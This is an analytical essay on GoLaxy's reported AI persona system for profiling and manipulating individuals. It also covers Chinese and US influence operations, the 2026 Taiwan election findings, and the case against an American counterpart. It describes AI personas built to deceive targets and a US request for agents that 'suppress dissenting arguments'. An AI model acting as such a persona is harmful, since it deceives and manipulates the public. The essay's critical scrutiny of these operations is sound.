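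To choose and understand its targets, the system would build a profile of each person's values, beliefs, emotional tendencies and vulnerabilities, and update it as the person posted. A generative model would then write messages suited to that person's tone and interests. Personas would deliver the messages, liking posts, leaving comments and, most ambitiously, holding what looked like conversations. According to the Taipei Times (2025), the Japanese newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported that the system also studies how targets speak, including their dialect, and invents a character with similar traits.

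Goldstein told The Record that ten years earlier, he would have targeted people by sorting them into groups using 10 or 20 variables, such as region, sex, politics and income, and that this was considered good enough. GoLaxy's design instead starts from one person. It closely resembles the software personas that Li Bicheng, the former PLA researcher, proposed in 2019, though the similarity doesn't show that they were part of the same project.

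It is unclear how much of the system existed when GoLaxy wrote about it. Some accounts say the personas run on DeepSeek, the Chinese language model, but the evidence for this is a statement on GoLaxy's website that its public platform had begun using the model. DeepSeek released R1, the version in question, in January 2025, after most of the dated files were written. Some undated pages may be more recent, but the files from 2020 and 2022 must describe either older technology or a plan.

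### From collecting data to running campaigns

The best-supported claim is that GoLaxy collects large amounts of data on people. The company advertises this business openly and says its products rely mainly on open-source data, and the files contain screenshots of profiles. The files also describe maps of Taiwanese government institutions, with their political leanings, attitudes to China and GPS coordinates, and profiles of more than 5,000 accounts belonging to Taiwanese people. They briefly mention data on US Navy ships near Taiwan, which could have come from public sources.

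The best-known figure in the files is 117, the number of American lawmakers GoLaxy profiled, but sources describe these lawmakers differently. Goldstein and Benson's essay has "at least 117 members of the U.S. Congress". Defense One calls them sitting lawmakers, and The Record calls them Republicans. By June 2026, an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2026) had expanded the group to every sitting member of Congress, which would be 535 people. The New York Times, whose reporters reviewed the documents, gives the most careful version. It reported that GoLaxy claimed to have profiles of 117 current and former members, and that all the representatives listed in the leaked files were Republicans. The newspaper thought the company had probably collected data on Democrats too. The safest wording is therefore "117 current and former members", since the files may not show that all 117 were Republicans.

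GoLaxy also claimed to track more than 2,000 other American political and public figures and 4,000 right-wing influencers and Trump supporters. The files don't show how detailed any of these profiles are or what the company does with them. A profile could be a psychological study or just a name, a photograph and some recent posts. Political consultants and embassies keep records of the second kind, which alone are not evidence of a planned operation.

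Good evidence, some of it from outside the leak, also ties GoLaxy to the state. A research institute of the state-owned Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company, and a deputy director of the institute chairs it. Sugon, a state-controlled supercomputer maker on the US export blacklist, invested in 2021. GoLaxy claimed in the files to have worked for the Ministry of State Security and for internal security agencies, and former American officials told The New York Times that US spy agencies had information confirming this. Outsiders can't check that information. A later Vanderbilt paper, *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026), says only that the firm "claims" to have worked for intelligence and military institutions.

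The evidence that GoLaxy has run campaigns is weaker, because it rests mostly on the company's own account. In 2020, Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong that made much political dissent a crime. According to the files, GoLaxy picked out thousands of participants and opinion leaders in the debate from 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter accounts, and used fake profiles to "correct" what it considered lies about the law. This was more than two years before ChatGPT, so it can't be an example of what today's language models do. It suggests that GoLaxy could sort accounts at scale and had some way of posting replies, perhaps with people writing them. The law's passage isn't evidence that the campaign worked, since Beijing could pass it without persuading anyone in Hong Kong.

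During the pandemic, GoLaxy tried to build support for China's "zero Covid" policy by using fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of the government's response. The New York Times likened the effort to the work of a Russian troll farm. This is the only campaign in the files with a visible outcome, and it was a poor one, since public opposition grew until the government dropped the policy.

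The files show that in December 2023, a month before Taiwan's presidential election, GoLaxy recommended messages that would exploit divisions among Taiwanese voters and suggested using bot networks to spread them. It had also gathered information on trends in political debate, which Goldstein and Benson think it "most likely" passed on. The New York Times could not tell from the documents whether GoLaxy had used GoPro to write and distribute anything. The guest essay mentions deepfakes and false corruption claims from the same election, but it attributes them to "China-aligned groups", not to GoLaxy. ASPI had linked much of that material to Spamouflage, and the reporting on the files does not connect Spamouflage to GoLaxy. Former officials and experts disagreed about whether GoLaxy's effort had worked.

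The claim that drew the most attention, that AI personas talk to people and change their minds, has the least evidence. Goldstein and Benson acknowledge in The Salt Lake Tribune essay that the documents "offered no specific examples of these conversations". Without a transcript, readers cannot judge whether the personas were convincing, how often they made mistakes, or whether a real person ever answered one. The essay nevertheless describes the technology as "already reshaping how public opinion can be manipulated on a large scale". The files support, at most, the narrower claim that GoLaxy designed such a system, wanted to sell it, and had done related work by simpler means.

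The files also do not show an operation in the United States. Former American officials said they had seen no evidence of one, although spy agencies had watched the company for signs that it might try. Goldstein and Benson suggest, based on the profiles, that GoLaxy may be preparing to expand to the United States. James Mulvenon, who studies Chinese information operations, takes the company seriously and says it has deep ties to the security services and the military. But he told the newspaper that it is an open question whether the Chinese "can actually do the things they say they can", because such operations "are harder than they sound".

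### What GoLaxy said, and what it deleted

GoLaxy denied building a bot network or psychological profiling tools, doing any work on Hong Kong or elections, and specially collecting data on US officials. It described itself as a "purely independent commercial enterprise" with no government affiliation and called the newspaper's information about it "misinformation". In the published parts of its statement, GoLaxy did not claim that the documents were forged.

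Some of these denials are more credible than others. The claim of independence is hard to reconcile with the company's founder and chairman, and with its own website, which named the Academy of Sciences as its founder. The denial about US officials is narrower than it sounds, because a firm that collects everyone's posts could hold profiles of 117 politicians without having "specially" sought them. The denial about bots and personas contradicts the files, and there is little outside evidence to show which is right.

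GoLaxy began removing pages from its website after The New York Times asked for comment. Goldstein said that he and his colleagues watched it happen almost in real time, and that a whole section on government relationships disappeared. According to Defense One, the company also removed a blog post showing that it had pitched its AI tools to senior police and security officials. The deletions support the claim that GoLaxy worked for the government and didn't want attention drawn to it, but they don't show whether its personas work. GoLaxy might also have deleted the pages because it was worried about American sanctions. China's embassy in Washington responded with a general statement about the country's AI regulations.

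### One company among many

The files look less unusual when GoLaxy is compared with other Chinese firms. In *Outsourcing Influence*, Ohlberg (2026) used company websites, procurement records and the leaked files to study the firms that monitor and steer public opinion for Chinese officials. She found a large industry with many competitors and no dominant supplier, and she treats GoLaxy as typical of it.

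The industry grew out of domestic politics. The Communist Party regards public anger as a threat, and officials who let a scandal spread online can lose their careers. By 2009, GoLaxy was already selling a monitoring system, and it cited the previous year's tainted milk powder scandal as an example of a crisis that software could catch early. Goldstein and Benson date the company's founding to 2010, so the product may be older than the firm in its present form. In 2016, the central government made offices at every level responsible for responding quickly to such incidents. Police bureaus, propaganda departments, courts, hospitals, universities and tax offices then became regular customers.

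Many of these companies also sell tools for posting comments, most of them semi-automated. One product, "Army Dog", lets an administrator assign tasks to human commentators, send them talking points, time their posts and track what they do. A rival system mainly monitors staff, simplifies their tasks and evaluates their performance. Such software would suit the police units that OpenAI described. Fully autonomous systems, including GoLaxy's, still seem to be mostly in testing. Ohlberg notes that researchers who examined the fake accounts named in the GoLaxy files found them at an early stage of development and saw no sign of sophisticated campaigns.

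Foreign platforms matter to these customers partly because Chinese citizens and emigrants use them. Even small cities with few international contacts now want their suppliers to cover Western social media and control thousands of fake accounts there. A smaller group of companies seeks military and intelligence clients. GoLaxy has publicly listed some, and an internal analysis called intelligent propaganda "a new model for future military operations". But military and intelligence bodies rarely publish what they buy, so a client list doesn't show whether they bought GoPro, a monitoring service or something else. Base 311's engineers had considered renting equipment from civilian firms like GoLaxy, but there is no public evidence that they did.

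The Academy of Sciences routinely turns its research into companies. GoLaxy came out of a software laboratory at the academy's Institute of Computing Technology, and other institutes have spin-offs in the same business. GoLaxy's files list one of these, Zhongke Ruijian, as a partner for creating virtual personas, so GoLaxy may have depended on a supplier for the most alarming part of its system.

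The files also show that GoLaxy had limited funding and struggled to create fake personas on Facebook. It called Western platforms "uncontrolled overseas environments". Those platforms look for coordinated fake accounts and remove them. According to Ohlberg, this pushed GoLaxy away from mass automation and towards methods that take more effort for each account. That weakens the argument that AI makes such operations almost free, because a model can write comments cheaply but posting them still requires accounts that the platforms don't remove. Ohlberg does expect generative AI to ease the shortage of foreign-language staff.

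A leak from another Academy spin-off, Geedge Networks, contains stronger evidence. Geedge makes censorship and surveillance equipment, and its files include meeting minutes and progress reports from research teams. Benson and Goldstein could use them to follow the teams as they ran short of advanced chips in 2024 and changed their methods. No comparable records, such as test results, error logs or customer complaints, have emerged for GoPro.

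### The search for the personas in Taiwan

Taiwan's local elections in November 2026 were a likely place to find personas like GoLaxy's, if any were in use. Benson's team at Vanderbilt looked for them with Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese non-profit that studies Chinese influence. They used a Vanderbilt tool that compares language patterns, tone and word choice to distinguish human writers from automated accounts. Webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, says they found inauthentic activity during October and November, some of it traditional, some AI-powered and some a hybrid of the two.

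The accounts posted about food, animals and celebrities, then gradually mixed in support for China and unification. Some spent months publishing provocative AI-generated pictures on Instagram before turning to politics on Threads, Meta's text-based platform, as the vote approached. Some attacked the ruling Democratic Progressive Party as corrupt and ineffective. Others appeared to support it while interacting with pro-China accounts in ways that spread Beijing's messages. Benson stressed the patience involved in building up invented identities for so long before using them. A group at Base 311 recommended a similar approach in 2018.

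The researchers called some of the accounts "cyberborgs" because they combined AI-generated images with posts by human operators. Some accounts posted during regular business hours, which suggests that employees ran them. Ohlberg found this semi-automated arrangement across the industry, with AI supplying an attractive face and a person doing much of the other work.

The team found no evidence of the individual targeting that GoLaxy's files describe. This result deserves some weight because the same Vanderbilt researchers had publicised those files and had good reason to want confirmation. But the search could have missed such targeting. A message tailored to one person is hard to recognise among public posts unless researchers can compare what different people receive, and private messages would not appear there at all. A tool that looks for machine-like writing is also least likely to catch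 the most convincing personas. The study is therefore some evidence against large-scale individual targeting in Taiwan, but it does not rule out smaller attempts.

It is also uncertain who ran the accounts. Barnes (2026), in *Personas falsas impulsionadas por IA estão em ação nas eleições de Taiwan*, a Brazilian reprint of the New York Times report, writes that they are believed to be controlled by groups aligned with the Chinese government. The reported findings do not tie any of them to GoLaxy. Even when a post's writing style suggests that a machine produced it, the style can't identify who paid for it.

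The accounts on Threads may have reached many people. On 4 December, CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026) reported that Doublethink Lab had found more than 25 million views on posts from 100 suspected accounts. The average of more than 250,000 views per account is far higher than Spamouflage's AI news anchors drew, but the total doesn't show how many of the viewers were Taiwanese voters.

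## Do these cases justify an American capability of the same kind?

Many Americans cite China as a reason for the United States to do more about influence operations. Some want the US military to have its own AI personas. Others want to find and expose Chinese ones, protect Americans' personal data or make the American case openly. The Chinese cases support some of these proposals much better than others.

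### Who wants what

The clearest requests for American personas come from US Special Operations Command, which coordinates the military's influence work on the internet. In 2023 it was looking for "next generation" deepfake videos, according to The Intercept (2023), an American investigative news site. A 2024 wish list from the Joint Special Operations Command, which handles the most secretive missions, described invented people with photographs good enough for a government ID and selfie videos with matching fake backgrounds that social media algorithms could not detect. The only stated use was gathering information from public forums (The Intercept, 2024). That is closer to spying than to propaganda, but the same personas can also be used to spread propaganda.

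The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) describes a broader request by Special Operations Command, which wanted AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, "to increase the scale of influence operations". The software would scrape online debate, reply to posts, "suppress dissenting arguments" and produce material for friendly accounts to cite. It would also research anyone trying to discredit the messages and write material aimed at that person. Planners would rehearse campaigns on simulations of individuals and whole societies.

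This is close to what GoLaxy described and needs the same caution. The document lists things the command hopes to buy over five to seven years, so it isn't evidence that the United States has them. In the passages The Intercept quoted, the command justifies the request by citing the speed of online debate and doesn't mention China.

William Marcellino of RAND, who co-wrote the 2023 study of Li Bicheng's designs, told The Intercept that Chinese groups had "explicitly designed" large-scale AI systems for public opinion warfare, and that countering such campaigns "likely requires AI at-scale responses". RAND's *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities* (2025) recommended that the armed services and Special Operations Command prioritize buying generative AI. Most of the uses it lists are routine, such as sorting data, planning, drafting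 and assessing results, but it also calls for the military to be able to mount campaigns "where appropriate".

RAND's Chinese example only weakly supports its argument. RAND says Spamouflage used generative AI, but it describes nearly 5,000 fake accounts that posed as American voters and spread messages copied from another site. Copying doesn't require generative AI, and RAND offers no evidence that the messages persuaded anyone.

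Congress is interested but vague. The Senate Armed Services Committee complained that the Pentagon lacked "strategic clarity" about cognitive warfare, according to HSToday's *Pentagon Lags Behind China in Realizing Strategies for Cognitive Warfare*. In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress then required the Pentagon to define the term by 31 March 2026. The Pentagon published no definition by that date, as the independent researcher Robert Green pointed out in Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare Runs on Data* (2026).

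In June 2026, an amendment before the House Armed Services Committee proposed renaming "military information support operations", the military's term for its influence work, as "psychological and cognitive warfare" in the law that lists special operations activities. Another amendment called for Special Operations Command to assess AI tools that map a population's mood and forecast its behaviour. The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would require a report on emerging technologies for cognitive warfare. In *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, Florida representative Cammack (2026) made a purely defensive proposal for a strategy to counter foreign influence. None of these provisions would require the military to build AI personas, although the new name might make such a programme easier to justify.

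In their Salt Lake Tribune essay, Goldstein and Benson, who publicised the GoLaxy files, wanted researchers to map how such operations work, the FBI to help platforms find false personas, and companies to improve their detection of AI-made content. They also wanted the Defense Department to target foreign influence networks, but they did not ask for an American equivalent of GoLaxy. Targeting these networks could include offensive action, such as hacking, without imitating them.

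The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), the think tank that studied "algorithmic cognitive warfare", called for closer intelligence work, faster public warnings, better protection of personal data and "truthful, accurate messaging", including efforts to reach people inside China. It acknowledged that there is often a significant gap between PLA doctrine and what the PLA can do.

### The argument for matching China

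None of these advocates sets out the whole argument for American personas, but a strong version would need four premises:

1. China uses AI personas, or systems close to them, in influence operations.
2. These systems change what people believe or do, or soon will.
3. American personas would deter China from using its own, or offset their effect.
4. The benefits would exceed the costs, including the cost of getting caught.

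The claim that China uses such systems is partly true. Chinese police and contractors use AI to write posts, make pictures and profile targets, and some of the accounts in Taiwan's 2026 elections combined AI images with human operators. But the autonomous personas Marcellino has in mind are known from designs and sales material, and the search in Taiwan found no sign of individual targeting. Advocates can reply that waiting for proof would be reckless, because military purchasing is slow and a country that starts only after its rival has a working system could be years behind. This is a good reason to do research and watch China closely, but it doesn't settle what the United States should build.

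The evidence that these operations work is weaker. Most of the Chinese campaigns reached almost nobody, and where they drew a large audience, as with Shadow Play or the Threads accounts, no one has shown that they changed people's minds. Frank Hoffman, a retired National Defense University scholar, wants the United States to develop both offensive and defensive cognitive warfare, but in *Assessing “Cognitive Warfare”* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) he cites Taiwanese research that found Beijing's efforts had not been very effective despite constant pressure.

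The best reply is that the technology is improving. A 2024 study in *PNAS Nexus*, quoted by The Intercept, found that AI-written text was nearly as persuasive to Americans as real foreign propaganda, and models have improved a great deal since then. But the study's participants had read the text, and the main problem for most Chinese campaigns is that very few people see their material.

Advocates could also say that these operations may have effects nobody has measured. Cole Livieratos, an Army officer who has worked on the service's information concepts, argues in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Is Cognitive Warfare Dead on Arrival?* that nobody will ever measure these effects precisely. Even advertisers, who have far better data, waste much of their money without knowing which part. He is probably right, but this also makes the case for American personas harder to make, because it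 would be just as hard to tell whether they work.

### Would American personas deter or offset Chinese ones?

Deterrence is the weakest part of the argument. For it to work, China would have to know about the American capability and fear it enough to hold back. Chinese military writers already believe that the United States runs large covert influence operations, and they cite real cases in which American accounts were exposed. They have mostly concluded that China needs to do more. Their reaction is the closest thing available to a test of deterrence, and it suggests that an American capability would not make China hold back.

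An advocate could argue that past American efforts were too weak to deter anyone, and that a stronger programme would give Beijing a reason to negotiate. This is possible, since the party clearly fears losing control of opinion at home. But censorship would keep most American personas from reaching the Chinese public, so they would mainly operate in other countries. An agreement to stop would also be very hard to verify, because neither government could be confident that it had found all of the other's fake accounts.

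It is also unclear how American personas would offset Chinese ones. Suppose a China-linked network spreads a forged document about a Taiwanese candidate. Invented Taiwanese accounts run from the United States could deny the story, but that would not remove the forgery. If someone exposed those accounts, their true denial would look like part of an American plot. Many real people in Taiwan can rebut such a story under their own names.

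Speed is the best argument for such a capability. Special Operations Command complained in its 2025 document that online debate moves too fast for its staff, and software could answer a rumour in minutes, before newspapers pick it up. But an embassy, a local fact-checking group or a candidate's own campaign could use the same software openly, so a fake persona would add only disguise. Disguise matters where people distrust anything that comes from Washington, but exposure would also do the most damage there.

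Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objects to calling any of this defence. She told The Intercept that offensive and defensive uses are "two sides of the same coin", because a system built to counter an adversary's propaganda can do what the adversary's system does.

The case is stronger in wartime. In a 2023 article for the Modern War Institute, the Army lawyer John Tramazzo argued that the military should develop deepfakes to deceive an enemy in armed conflict, for example by making a commander appear to be in several places at once. The law of armed conflict doesn't prohibit deception, and such deepfakes could save lives. But he opposed using them in competition short of war, because he thought the damage to American credibility would outweigh any benefit. Andrew Lohn, a former National Security Council official, made a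 similar distinction, telling The Intercept that he would not worry much if foreign soldiers were misled about when and how an American special operation would arrive.

However, armies would want to be able to deceive an enemy in wartime regardless of what GoLaxy or Spamouflage has done. The Chinese cases concern civilians in peacetime, so a capability "of the same kind" would also have to be aimed at civilians.

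### The American record

The United States has already tried covert influence online. In 2022, Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory exposed a network of pro-Western accounts on Twitter, Facebook and other platforms. According to The Intercept, US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, had secretly operated Twitter and Facebook accounts in the network. These accounts promoted bogus news articles with talking points against Russia and Iran, and some of the accounts had AI-generated profile pictures. They attracted little engagement on either platform, and Meta and Twitter removed them.

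Like Spamouflage, the American operation used AI faces and attracted little interest, and Graphika helped expose both. The American operators had an advantage that China's lacked, because Special Operations Command had persuaded Twitter to permit a network of sham accounts that violated Twitter's own policies. One story from that network claimed that Iran's government was stealing the organs of Afghan civilians. Emerson Brooking, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Atlantic Council, thinks AI tends to make such campaigns "stupider, not more effective". He told The Intercept that American efforts of this kind "have not worked very well" and can backfire when the public learns of them.

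Brooking made his complaint about quality in August 2025, and it may not apply as models improve. He also worries that officers who know little about a country may ask a model what people there think and get back their own assumptions, a problem that better writing would do little to fix.

The campaign against China's Sinovac COVID-19 vaccine was worse. Reuters revealed in 2024 that the Pentagon had used fake social media accounts to turn people in the Philippines against it. The posts called the vaccine fake, though the World Health Organization described it as safe and effective. The Pentagon feared that the vaccine would draw Asian countries closer to Beijing. General Jonathan Braga, who led special operations in the Pacific, had pressed his superiors to "fight back" against China in the information space.

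These posts put the argument for matching China into practice, and it is hard to see how they could have been worthwhile. If they worked, they discouraged people in an allied country from taking a useful vaccine during a pandemic. If they didn't, the United States took the risk without any benefit and gave Beijing a true story to tell about American disinformation.

Even if the fault lay in the message, human oversight wouldn't guarantee that a future programme would tell the truth. Special Operations Command says that its AI tools operate under rules requiring human oversight, but such oversight didn't prevent the vaccine campaign, which a general had championed. The command also says that its online operations don't target Americans. But the 2025 request included investigating people who try to discredit the command's messages, and in 2022 those people worked for an American company and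 an American university. To avoid targeting Americans, the command would have to leave alone some of the researchers most likely to expose it.

Daniel Byman, a security scholar at Georgetown University, told The Intercept he worries that some Americans may become more suspicious of information from their own government. Older polling suggests that the public also dislikes the practice itself. Livieratos cites a CBS News poll from February 2002, five months after the September 11 attacks, in which 74% of Americans disapproved of the government using disinformation or false stories. A smaller share, 53%, opposed the torture of suspected terrorists in other polls from that time. The polls are nearly 25 years old, but they were taken when support for military action was close to its peak.

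Congress has been unreliable too. It cut the military's budget for information operations by 74% between 2009 and 2015, partly because nobody could show what the money achieved. It could easily make similar cuts to an American persona programme, especially after a scandal.

The two countries' programmes also help justify each other. A PLA analyst could read Special Operations Command's 2025 wish list as some Americans have read the GoLaxy files, and conclude that the United States already has an automated propaganda machine. American restraint probably wouldn't stop China, whose industry grew out of the party's wish to control Chinese citizens. But a new American programme would give Chinese advocates of expansion better evidence than they have now.

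### Defence, and the cuts to it

The evidence for defence is better. Ohlberg found that enforcement by Western platforms pushed GoLaxy away from mass automation. No comparable evidence shows that American propaganda has slowed a Chinese operation.

Defensive proposals also have weaknesses. Green argues that the United States should treat data protection as a form of defence because cognitive warfare depends on personal data, which lets an operator tailor messages to each target. He points to China-linked thefts from the Office of Personnel Management, which holds federal employees' records, and from the credit agency Equifax. Protecting such data is worthwhile anyway, because spies can use it. But most of the Chinese operations found so far did not need personal data, and stronger rules can't recover what China already has. Detection will also get harder as personas improve, and open messaging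 will be hard to get past Chinese censorship.

While Special Operations Command was asking for AI agents, the US government was cutting back its defences against foreign influence. Hoffman wrote in November 2025 that the government had closed intelligence and law enforcement offices that countered such influence, and he called the decision misguided. The closures are a particular problem for Goldstein and Benson's plan, which relies on the FBI to work with platforms.

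Some defences were still in place in 2026. Green lists a Justice Department programme that restricts bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive data to countries such as China. The Army had shut down its 1st Information Operations Command but was setting up regional detachments as part of a reorganisation. OpenAI and Meta continued to publish their findings, and Vanderbilt worked with Doublethink Lab in Taiwan.

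Private investigators can't do everything a government can, though. OpenAI sees only what people do with its own models, and no company can compel a Chinese contractor's American suppliers or banks to hand over records. Publishing some of what American spy agencies reportedly know about GoLaxy would help outsiders judge how much of its system is real, and would cost far less than building an American version.
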